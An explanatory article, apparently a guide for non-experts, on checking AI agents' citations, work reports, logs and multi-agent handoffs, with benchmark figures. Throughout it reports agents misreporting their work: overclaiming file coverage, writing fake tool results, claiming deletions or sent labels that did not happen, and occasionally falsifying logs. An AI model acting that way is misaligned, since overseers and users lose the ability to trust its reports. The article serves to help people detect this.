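| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who opens a citation and checks only that the page works and is about the right subject learns almost nothing about whether it supports the claim. Most citation failures show up only when she compares the passage with the claim.

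The gap between these agents and Google's Overviews is partly due to stricter scoring. Onweller and colleagues compared each claim with one cited page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both. They also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have applied to only some of them. And they counted a claim as failed if the judge was uncertain.

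When the researchers let agents search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when combining many sources, but they did not test this directly. A long list of references is therefore no reason to skip the check. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes how citations in multi-agent systems can also go wrong as information passes from one agent to another.

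### Whether sources help people catch wrong answers

These failure rates describe the citations, while Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what people do with sources when the AI's answer is wrong. In August 2024 they asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, all with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

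The experiment varied whether Theta's answer was right or wrong, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three clickable sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once, in random order and with randomly assigned questions. Theta was therefore wrong exactly half the time, which participants did not know. They could open the sources, but the researchers asked them not to search the web.

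The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sources only | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Sources and explanation | 79.9% | 23.1% |
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 17.2% |

Sources helped people whether Theta was right or wrong. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta in both cases, so they helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong.

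Even with sources, people were right less than half the time when Theta was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones. This makes the experiment a good model of a non-expert facing a believable error, but people would probably do better on easier questions.

The best format also depends on how often the AI is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered 74% of questions correctly with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. People would answer more questions correctly with sources alone only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time. A user who wants to catch errors may still benefit from looking at the sources before the explanation.

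Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and only 45 clicked on at least one for each of the four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw sources but did not click. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%.

Kim and colleagues assigned the sources at random, but participants chose whether to click them. People who clicked may already have been more careful or more sceptical, so clicking may not have caused the whole difference. If clicking did cause all of it, opening a source corrected only about 17% of the errors that people would otherwise have accepted. That is a rough estimate of the detection rate, d, and is far below the 60% in the earlier examples. People who clicked also spent about a minute longer on each question.

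The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so bad citations don't explain why 63% of those who clicked still got the answer wrong. The researchers recorded clicks but not what people read, and some participants may have opened a page without finding the relevant passage. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT was wrong and they checked its sources, they reached the correct answer seven times and accepted the wrong one four times. In one of the seven, ChatGPT had used the wrong board size in a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board, and the participant noticed after looking at the sources. Eleven cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and people probably check more carefully when a researcher is listening.

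Some errors were visible without opening a source. In the wrong answer about Brazil, the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half, not two thirds. Participants answered correctly 30.3% of the time when a wrong explanation contradicted itself like this, compared with 16.7% when it was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Still, a user can compare the figures within an answer in seconds, before opening any source.

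### Claims that the source cannot settle

A claim's source may neither confirm nor contradict it. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how 22 people and an automatic checker handled such claims. FYI is a browser extension for checking an article against the dataset behind it. It has an automatic checker and a chatbot, both based on GPT-4.1, as well as a data table and a charting tool.

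The participants read an article about the film industry, based on data for 1,724 films, in which the researchers had planted six claims. The data supported three, two were misleading, and one was unverifiable, meaning the data could neither confirm nor refute it. Participants chose which claims to investigate and which tools to use, then labelled each claim as verified, misleading or unverifiable. The table covers the 79 cases in which both the participant and the checker judged a planted claim.

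| Type of claim | Checker correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the data | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
| Unverifiable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 56 of 79 (71%) | 60 of 79 (76%) |

The checker labelled the unverifiable claim as verified or misleading all five times, although "unverifiable" was one of its options. Five verdicts on one claim cannot establish how often this happens, but they show why a user should not treat a checker's confident verdict as proof that the source contains an answer.

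Both the checker and the participants did poorly on the misleading claims. Most of the mistakes involved a sentence that correctly stated that dramas have the highest average rating, then concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which goes far beyond the data. A user can guard against this by splitting such a sentence and checking each part, as several participants did.

The participants came from fields such as computer science and data science and rated their experience with data visualisation at 5.7 out of 7 on average, so they were not typical non-experts. People with less experience of data might do worse on the misleading claims, and might not notice their mistakes. Even these participants reported an average confidence of 6.6 out of 7 when they labelled a claim as verified, although they gave that label to nearly half of the misleading claims they judged. Many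 also saw the checker's verdict before giving their own, so the two columns are not independent.

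## Checking an agent's report against the log of what it did

Comparing a claim with its source doesn't show whether the agent has described its own work accurately. An agent can cite a real price list and still wrongly report that it looked up every price. The user needs the agent's log to check that statement.

### What a log contains

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, write each step of a run as

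sₜ = (rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

where r is the reasoning the model wrote, a is the action it took, and o is the observation, meaning whatever came back. At the start of each step, the agent sees the user's request and what earlier steps produced. In the last step, the final report takes the place of the observation. Logs usually also record where an action took place, such as a web address or file name.

The table shows a log that the agent in the museum example might have left.

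| Step | Reasoning | Action and place | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I need the ticket prices." | Opened the museum's ticket page | Adults $40, under-threes free, and a closed tab labelled "Other tickets" |
| 2 | "Now the annual pass." | Opened the museum's membership page | Family pass $280, with a link to the terms |
| 3 | "No price for a five-year-old. I'll use $30, which is typical." | Entered 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) − 280 in a calculator | 160 |
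| 4 | "I have everything I need." | Sent the final report | |

The final report reads: "I checked the official price list. The pass will save you $160."

The model wrote the reasoning and the final report. The software that runs the agent recorded the actions, and the museum's website and the calculator supplied the results. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) also separates what an agent enters into a tool from what the tool returns, because the model chose the input. Step 3 proves that the agent used $30 in a calculation, but not that $30 is a real price. The calculator did return 160, but that figure is reliable only if the agent entered the right numbers.

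Only log entries that the model did not write, such as tool calls and their results, can show that its report is wrong. If the model writes in both its reasoning and its report that the agent read the full price list, it has made the same unsupported statement twice. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* makes the same distinction, treating an agent's plan and report as narration and the list of tool calls as the record that the agent does not compose.

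A reader can still use the agent's reasoning to decide where to look. In step 3, the agent wrote that it would use a typical price, but its report didn't mention this. Many logs contain little reasoning, though. Of the 5,851 real coding sessions in *Plans They Abandon*, only 11.5% had any reasoning entries, and half of those entries were no longer than about 40 characters, which suggests that they were summaries.

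Text that looks like a tool's result may also come from the model. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Amazon. One agent, asked to return an Amazon order, wrote tool results and return numbers into its own message, then reported success. The software had recorded login errors and no successful return. So a reader should check that the log itself labels an entry as a tool's result.

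### Comparing the report with the log

Checking a report against the log tests whether the report is faithful to the work, which is a narrower question than whether the answer is right. In *MCAIR*, Xu and colleagues call a report unfaithful if it claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required and the log does not support this. A report that admits the agent failed is therefore faithful. If the museum agent had written "I couldn't find the child price, so I assumed $30", its report would have been faithful, although the $160 would still have been wrong.

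The user starts by listing the report's statements about what the agent did. Starting with the log would take much longer because reports mention so few of the logged actions, about one in eleven in the sessions that *Plans They Abandon* covers.

Different statements in an agent's report need different evidence from the log. "I opened the price page" should have a matching action. "I did not change your settings" is supported if no action involves the settings. "The form now works" needs a successful test of the form as well as an edit to it.

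Some statements are true but easy to misread. Smyth and colleagues compared agents' reports with their logs. In one run, an agent stated that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a program, but it had opened only 136 of them. The statement was still true because a computer can compile a file without the model reading it. To check a statement like this, the user can ask what the agent would have had to do for it to be useful to her, then look for that in the log. Here, the agent would have had to read all 221 files.

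Next, she searches the log for the matching action by file name, web address or email recipient. If the agent claims to have read "all" the files, she can compare the log with her own list. One command can open many files, so if a file name is missing, she should look at what the commands returned before concluding that the agent skipped the file.

She can check a figure by finding where it first appears in the log. In the museum log, $40 first appears in the text of the ticket page. But $30 first appears in the agent's reasoning, and no earlier step returned a page with a child price, so the agent must have guessed it or taken it from somewhere outside the log.

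After finding an action in the log, a reader also needs to check its result, because the action may have failed or returned something different from what the agent reported. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that ran a program to check code for errors but kept only one line of the program's output: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean." The line showed that the check had run but not whether it had found any errors, and a later check did find one.

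The user also looks for steps that should be in the log but aren't. It helps to list the expected steps before reading the log. Vineis and colleagues similarly split a user's goal into requirements small enough to check one at a time. The museum question needs the adult price, the prices for a five-year-old and a two-year-old, the price of the pass, and the terms of the pass. The log contains results for three of these. The agent never opened the tab with the child price or the link to the terms, so the user should look at both herself.

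Finally, if the task was meant to change something, she checks whether it changed. In another *AgentDecept* task, an agent assigned to clean up a Gmail account used up its search quota and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible conversations. The user could have opened the mailbox and seen that they were still there.

A user checking an agent's report should open the result as well as confirm that it exists. One agent had to forward an email with a return label but could not read the attachment. It wrote its own text file, gave it the original file name, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The sent folder would show a message with the right attachment name, so the user would have to open the attachment to discover the substitution.

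Zhang and colleagues point out in *HANSEL* that an agent may have sorted or filtered the results on a web page, and that these settings can disappear when the user follows the link. The user then has to reapply them before comparing the page with the agent's answer.

Some tasks, such as reviewing a set of documents, produce only a report. The log is then the main evidence that the agent read the documents, because there is no changed mailbox or shopping cart to inspect.

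### How often agents overclaim in file reviews

Smyth and colleagues studied such reviews in *OverclaimBench*, the set of tests behind their September 2026 paper. They gave twelve models five tasks, each with 100 to 519 files to review. One task was to check 240 mathematical proofs, another was to plan a software team's next few weeks of work from its list of outstanding problems, and the other three were to review computer code. Each model attempted every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

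The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each set of files, such as a backup job that reported success while failing. They confirmed that each of the eight proprietary models could process all the files in a task at once.

To measure coverage, they counted a file as "touched" if a tool result returned to the agent or one of its subagents contained at least one line that appeared only in that file. Seeing the file's name was not enough. This measure is generous, since one line from a long document counts. In the 67.9% of runs reported earlier as incomplete, at least one file failed even this test.

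A language model then compared each incomplete run's report with the list of untouched files. When the researchers repeated this step eight times, the model gave the same verdict every time for 91% of the runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
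| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

The last two rows are the misleading runs, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete ones. Of the 988 runs that admitted no gap, only 366 (37%) had touched every file, so on these tasks a report that mentioned no gap was more likely to come from an incomplete review than a complete one.

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. A user could have caught this without knowing any mathematics, because the log contained text from only one proof.

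Agents that claimed a complete review without doing one missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Much of this difference arose because agents had not read the relevant text. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, partly because many of these runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find. But their users knew that work remained. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you", so a user could send the agent back to those proofs.

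These rates do not carry over to other tasks. The researchers chose large collections with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The number of files an agent touched also varied greatly between tasks, and it rose when the researchers required the agent to use subagents (see the next section).

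The *AgentDecept* results show how much the task can affect whether an agent misleads the user. Zhang and colleagues put agents under pressure to depart from the user's request, for example with a corrupted file or a message from a supposed authority, but their automated judge found no misleading report in 472 runs by Claude Opus 5. The highest rate was 24.8%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *OverclaimBench*, Claude Opus 5 misled the user in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. The two studies use different definitions, and the *AgentDecept* rates include runs in which nothing went wrong, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a model's good record on errands in Gmail is weak evidence that it will report accurately on long reviews.

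### False reports in everyday use

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports* examined sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own projects. The researchers sampled 435 work reports and compared their claims with the preceding conversation and tool records. They found that 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. Of these reports, 100 contained two or more.

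In *OverclaimBench*, 54.6% of all runs misled the user about coverage. The work-report study found a lower rate even though it counted any kind of unfaithful claim, which is further evidence that the file reviews were an unusually hard test. That study's sample is also biased, because the sessions came from developers who chose to publish their logs.

The researchers also collected 339 false or unsupported claims that the agent admitted or corrected after users challenged them. The table shows the four kinds they found, with a question the user can ask about each. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit more than one kind.

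| Kind of claim | Share | Example | Question for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place | Which parts of my request did the agent finish and test? |
| Misreported result | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, but it had 10 | What number or result did the tool return? |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for a missing sound without ruling out the others | What evidence points to this cause and no other? |
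| Evidence about something else | 8.3% | The agent called a new version of a service healthy, but the test result was for the old one | Does the result concern this item and this version? |

Overstated claims of success are hard to spot because the agent has often done real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had combined the changes correctly and passed 225 tests, so a user who checked the log only for signs of activity would have found plenty.

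Dealing with a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Some cases took much longer, so the means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking, and they cover only claims that somebody noticed.

Agents' reports are less likely to be wrong when they admit a problem. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build or improve other agents and compared the final reports with the records. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports from one group of tasks and 3 of 19 from another, but contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure. Nine false reports are too few for a firm rule, but they give a user with limited time a reason to check claims of full completion first.

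Users' complaints show which problems people notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, October 2026) classifies the ways agents depart from what users expect when delegating a task. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to identify 4,367 that described such a failure. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

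False accounts of the agent's own actions made up 679 of these failures (10.3%), the fourth-largest category. In one post, a user said an agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had missed one. In the largest category, with 1,017 failures, agents kept running without making progress.

The counts don't measure how common each failure is, because people post only about failures they notice and care about. Most of the larger Reddit communities also focused on coding. When the researchers described the categories to 73 experienced users of agents, the share who had encountered each failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit.

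The same users rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The failures they considered more serious tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice, including false accounts of the agent's actions. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and their ratings were impressions, not measured detection rates. The ratings still suggest that users should check reports even when they don't look suspicious.

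### What a log cannot show

A log can show that an agent opened a document, but not that the agent understood it. In *OverclaimBench*, even agents that had seen every line of a planted defect failed to report it about one time in six. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked it line by line. The log would have confirmed that the model had been given the whole proof.

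An agent can also open a document without reading all of it. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent saw less than half of the unique lines. To check an agent's claim that it read everything, the user has to look at how much text it received.

The reasoning in a log is weak evidence for an answer, even when it sounds sensible. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' written explanations left out what had influenced their answers. An agent could write "the museum charges $30 for children" because it remembered another museum's price, and the sentence would look the same as one that came from the price list.

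Logs can be incomplete. The work-report researchers could not settle 56 of their initial 395 disputed claims because the records did not show the state of the work at the time. Some products store subagents' actions separately, so a user who reads only the main agent's log may wrongly conclude that no agent opened a file. In rare cases, agents have also falsified entries in their logs.

A missing step is strong evidence against a claim only if the log would normally record that step. Even then, the user may not need to see every step to accept the claim. In one session, an agent reported that installing software had created a file. The log showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but the agent never looked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file. A non-expert might not know this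 and so might reject a correct claim.

### Which parts a non-expert can read

A non-expert can read much of a log from a web search or an errand, but less of one from a programming task.

| Part of the log | What a non-expert can check | What may need technical skill |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Whether the agent opened the page and whether the figure is on it | Recreating a page that depends on filters or a login |
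| Files | Whether the names match the list she supplied | Reading a command that opens many files at once |
| Emails, bookings and purchases | Whether the message, booking or item exists | Interpreting a program's raw response |
| Error messages | Whether words such as "failed" or "denied" appear | Deciding whether the agent recovered from the error |
| Tests | Whether the agent ran one after its last change | Judging whether the test covers what the agent claims |
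| Changes to code | Which files the agent changed | Judging whether the change does what the agent claims |

A long log is hard to check even when its wording is simple. Vineis and colleagues note that logs are often too long and complex for people without technical skills to inspect, and Zhang and colleagues add in *HANSEL* that most tools for reading them are built for developers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people missed errors in long lists of steps and that summaries could hide errors (see the later section on displays). Searching the log for a specific figure or file name avoids some of this reading.

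A user who can't read the log could ask a second AI model to compare it with the report. The work-report researchers tried this by simply asking GPT-6 Astra, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It found 60% of the unfaithful claims, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then built FaithDetector, a checker that gives the same model detailed guidance based on the four kinds of false claim. It found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The researchers warn that their own labels may share some of the checker's errors, which would make these figures too high.

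Weaker models may accept too many unsupported claims. In *Plans They Abandon*, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, judged claims that simple text matching could not settle. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person had found unsupported by the log. The user can ask the checking model to quote the log entry behind each verdict, then search the log for that entry and see whether it came from a tool or from the agent.

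## Checking the work of several agents

When several agents divide a task, the agent that writes the final report may work only from the other agents' handoffs and never see the sources. A user can find that the report matches that agent's log and still have a wrong answer, because another agent made the mistake.

### How a guess turns into a fact

Suppose three agents split the work on the museum question. A search agent collects the prices, a calculating agent works out the saving, and a writing agent produces the report. The search agent doesn't open the tab with the child price, so it guesses the price.

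| Agent | What it had in front of it | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent | The ticket page, with the "Other tickets" tab closed, and the membership page | "Adults $40, under-threes free, child of five about $30, family pass $280" |
| Calculating agent | The search agent's handoff | "Child 30, saving 160" |
| Writing agent | The calculating agent's handoff | "Child tickets cost $30. The pass will save you $160." |

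Only the word "about" showed that the price was a guess, and it disappeared when the calculating agent put the price into a sum, which needs a plain number. Nothing in the last two agents' logs looks wrong, because the arithmetic is correct and the writing agent copied the figures accurately.

Other errors pass from agent to agent in the same way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which an outdated search result leads to a plausible but wrong plan, a worker agent carries out the plan as written, and a checking agent detects the problem late.

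A subagent's answer can also look like better evidence than it is. Smyth and colleagues describe several coding products in which an agent starts a subagent by calling a tool. The answer can then appear in the log as a tool result, even though a model wrote it, so a reader should check it like any other agent's report.

### Tracing a claim to its origin

The user starts from a claim in the final report and works backwards:

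1. She searches the handoffs for the claim's figure, name or date.
2. At each handoff, she compares what the agent received with what it passed on, and notes any change in wording, such as a lost "about" or "up to".
3. She stops at the agent that first stated the claim, which is the one that passed it on without having received it from another agent.
4. She looks at what that agent had in front of it at the time, such as a web page, a tool result or nothing relevant.
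5. If she can correct the claim, she works forward again to see what else changes.

In the museum example, the writing agent and the calculating agent both received the figure of 30, so neither invented it. The search agent had a page that listed the adult price but not the child price. The user opens the closed tab, finds $25, repeats the calculation and gets a saving of $140.

Sometimes the cause of a problem lies outside the agents. A page that failed to load, or a file that an agent had no permission to open, can make a reasonable action look careless. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends ruling out such causes before blaming an agent, and leaving the verdict open when the evidence fits several explanations.

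Tracing also can't detect missing work. If no agent had the job of reading the terms of the pass, no handoff would contain a false statement about them. The user can look for such gaps by comparing her question with the instructions the lead agent gave its subagents.

Researchers disagree about which agent to blame when several could have prevented an error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for a "decisive error", an action that would have made the task succeed if the agent had got it right. If there are several, they choose the earliest, which in the museum example is the search agent's guess. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, make an exception when a later agent had the job of catching the mistake. They would blame the writing agent if it had been told to verify every price.

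A user who only wants the right figure needs to know where the wrong one came from. If she plans to use the system again, the missed check matters more because it could let other errors through.

### How well people and models find the fault

Finding the agent and step responsible for a failed run is called failure attribution, and it is slow even for experts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts in AI agents labelled the agent and step at fault in each log, which took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

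The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, an older model. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on logs from the same collection. The short runs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

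| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The newer models are much better at finding the step, but still miss it about half the time on short runs and more often on long ones. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have included only 28 long runs, so small differences between models aren't reliable.

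A model that names the wrong step may still be close to the right one. On the long runs, GPT-4o found the exact step only about 4% of the time when it read the whole log at once, but it came within five steps in 43% of cases. A user who asks a model where a run went wrong is therefore more likely to find the error by also reading the steps on either side of the one it names.

The contents of the log also matter. Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs and recorded what each agent received as well as what it produced. With these complete logs and information about how the system was set up, an AI judge named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3%. With only the agents' outputs, it named the right agent 54% of the time and the right step 17%. The researchers also estimated that outputs alone were not enough to reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in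 the older collection.

All these tests used runs that had already failed. In the 65.9% and 30.3% results, the judge also had the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent and 26.1% for identifying the step. A family reading the museum report doesn't have the correct answer and doesn't know that anything went wrong.

Neither study tested non-experts. Tracing one figure should be easier than diagnosing a whole run, because the user can search for the figure, but the studies did not measure how often people trace one successfully.

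### More coverage, but fewer admitted gaps

Dividing a long task among several agents can improve the work while making its gaps harder to see. Smyth and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with the file reviews from *OverclaimBench*. Each of six models attempted each of five tasks 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with them prohibited, for a total of 1,200 runs.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
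|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that did not disclose the gap | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, and the total number of misleading reports fell by about a third. But when a review was still incomplete, the report left this out 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. The 83% is for Claude Opus 5, which left only six reviews incomplete.

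Among reports that mentioned no gap, the review had touched every file in 258 of 534 cases (48%) without subagents and in 405 of 588 (69%) with them. A user who reads such a report can therefore be somewhat more confident that the work is complete if subagents were used, but almost a third of the reports with subagents still omitted a gap.

The rise in the share of misleading reports came mainly from the Claude models. The GPT models rarely reported gaps under either condition. One possible explanation for the rise is that a lead agent may lack information about which files its subagents skipped, but the experiment did not test this. The reviews that stayed incomplete with subagents may also have been unusual in other ways.

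To check coverage, the user has to compare her list of files with the logs of the lead agent and every subagent. If the product doesn't show subagents' logs, she can ask for a list of unread files, but that list will be another report from the same system.

### Why agreement can mislead

If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 1 of every 1,000 cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

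Now suppose all three agents read the same web page, and errors on that page account for 8 percentage points of each agent's 10% error rate. All three are then wrong together about 8% of the time, 80 times as often as before, although each agent is just as accurate.

When a user sees three matching answers, the chance that they are wrong depends on whether the agents' errors are independent. If they are, all three answers are right in 72.9% of cases and all wrong in 0.1%, so a matching answer has at most about a 0.14% chance of being wrong. With the shared page, the chance is about 8.5%, barely below the 10% error rate of a single agent.

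The user should therefore count the separate sources behind an answer, not the agents that repeat it. In the museum example, three agents give the child price as $30, but none of them has a source for it.

Models can also make the same mistakes without reading the same page. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a given false claim with probability

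p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

When both rates are 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. The researchers measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family, which gives 4.2%, and 0.26 between models from different families, which gives 3.3%. Using models from different families helps a little, but 3.3% is still more than three times the 1% for independent errors.

In the researchers' own data, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. By another measure, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors in the models' written answers were about as strongly correlated as errors in those verdicts.

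*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that sharing a developer had a similarly small effect. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, and having the same developer added only about two percentage points. More accurate models were also more likely to agree on their wrong answers. Asking another company's model therefore helps only a little, and the user gains more from a second source.

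Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

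Agreement was still some evidence that a verdict was correct. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the majority verdict across all items. But independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so results may differ for factual questions.

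Disagreement can be more useful, because at least one model is often right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, far more than the majority vote did. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), at least one of 52 models was right on each of 130 graduate-level science questions. But on a set of mathematics problems, 17 models were all wrong at once 5.2% of the time. A non-expert can use a conflict between models to decide which claim to check against a source.

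She can also look for contradictions by asking each agent about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. An agent that accepts both "the pass is valid in August" and "the pass is not valid in August" must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to look for errors that two models shared, and caught between 30% and 78% of them in the models' written answers, depending on the setting. In the rest, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent but wrong.

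### How people respond when agents agree

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that anyone can set up several agents based on the same data, so the number of agents that share an opinion doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. People may still treat agreement as evidence of accuracy.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use advice from several AIs. The 348 participants made predictions from short profiles, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made an initial prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. Each AI was a simple statistical model with 70% accuracy, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for the models' predictions.

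People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five didn't improve accuracy further. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding when to rely on the advice. The researchers controlled the number of AIs but not how much they agreed, so some of the differences between levels of agreement may reflect how hard each case was.

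Agreement from just one of several agents can also reinforce a person's mistake. In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams, each with two AI teammates. The human players agreed on an answer before seeing the AIs' suggestions. When one AI repeated the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the other AI's correct suggestion more often, in 64.5% of cases.

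When the humans and the AIs disagreed, choosing an answer by the AIs' stated confidence did about as well as chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, making teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. The players knew a lot about trivia, so non-experts may respond differently.

Showing people a conflict does not always make them better at resolving it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice split into parts, each based on a different kind of input. The parts could agree or conflict. This format changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. The parts came from one AI system, so the result may not apply to separate agents.

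### A second AI as checker or opponent

Many multi-agent systems include an agent that checks the others, but it helps only if it looks at better evidence than they did. If it receives the handoff "child 30" and repeats the calculation, it will approve the $160. It has to open the price list to find the mistake.

An agent may also check less as its teammates build up a good record. Chen measured this in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), using a game in which four agents had to combine their answers into a password. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submitted a wrong password was eliminated, but if no agent submitted a password, the game eliminated one at random. Three of the agents used the model under test, and Chen controlled how often the fourth was right.

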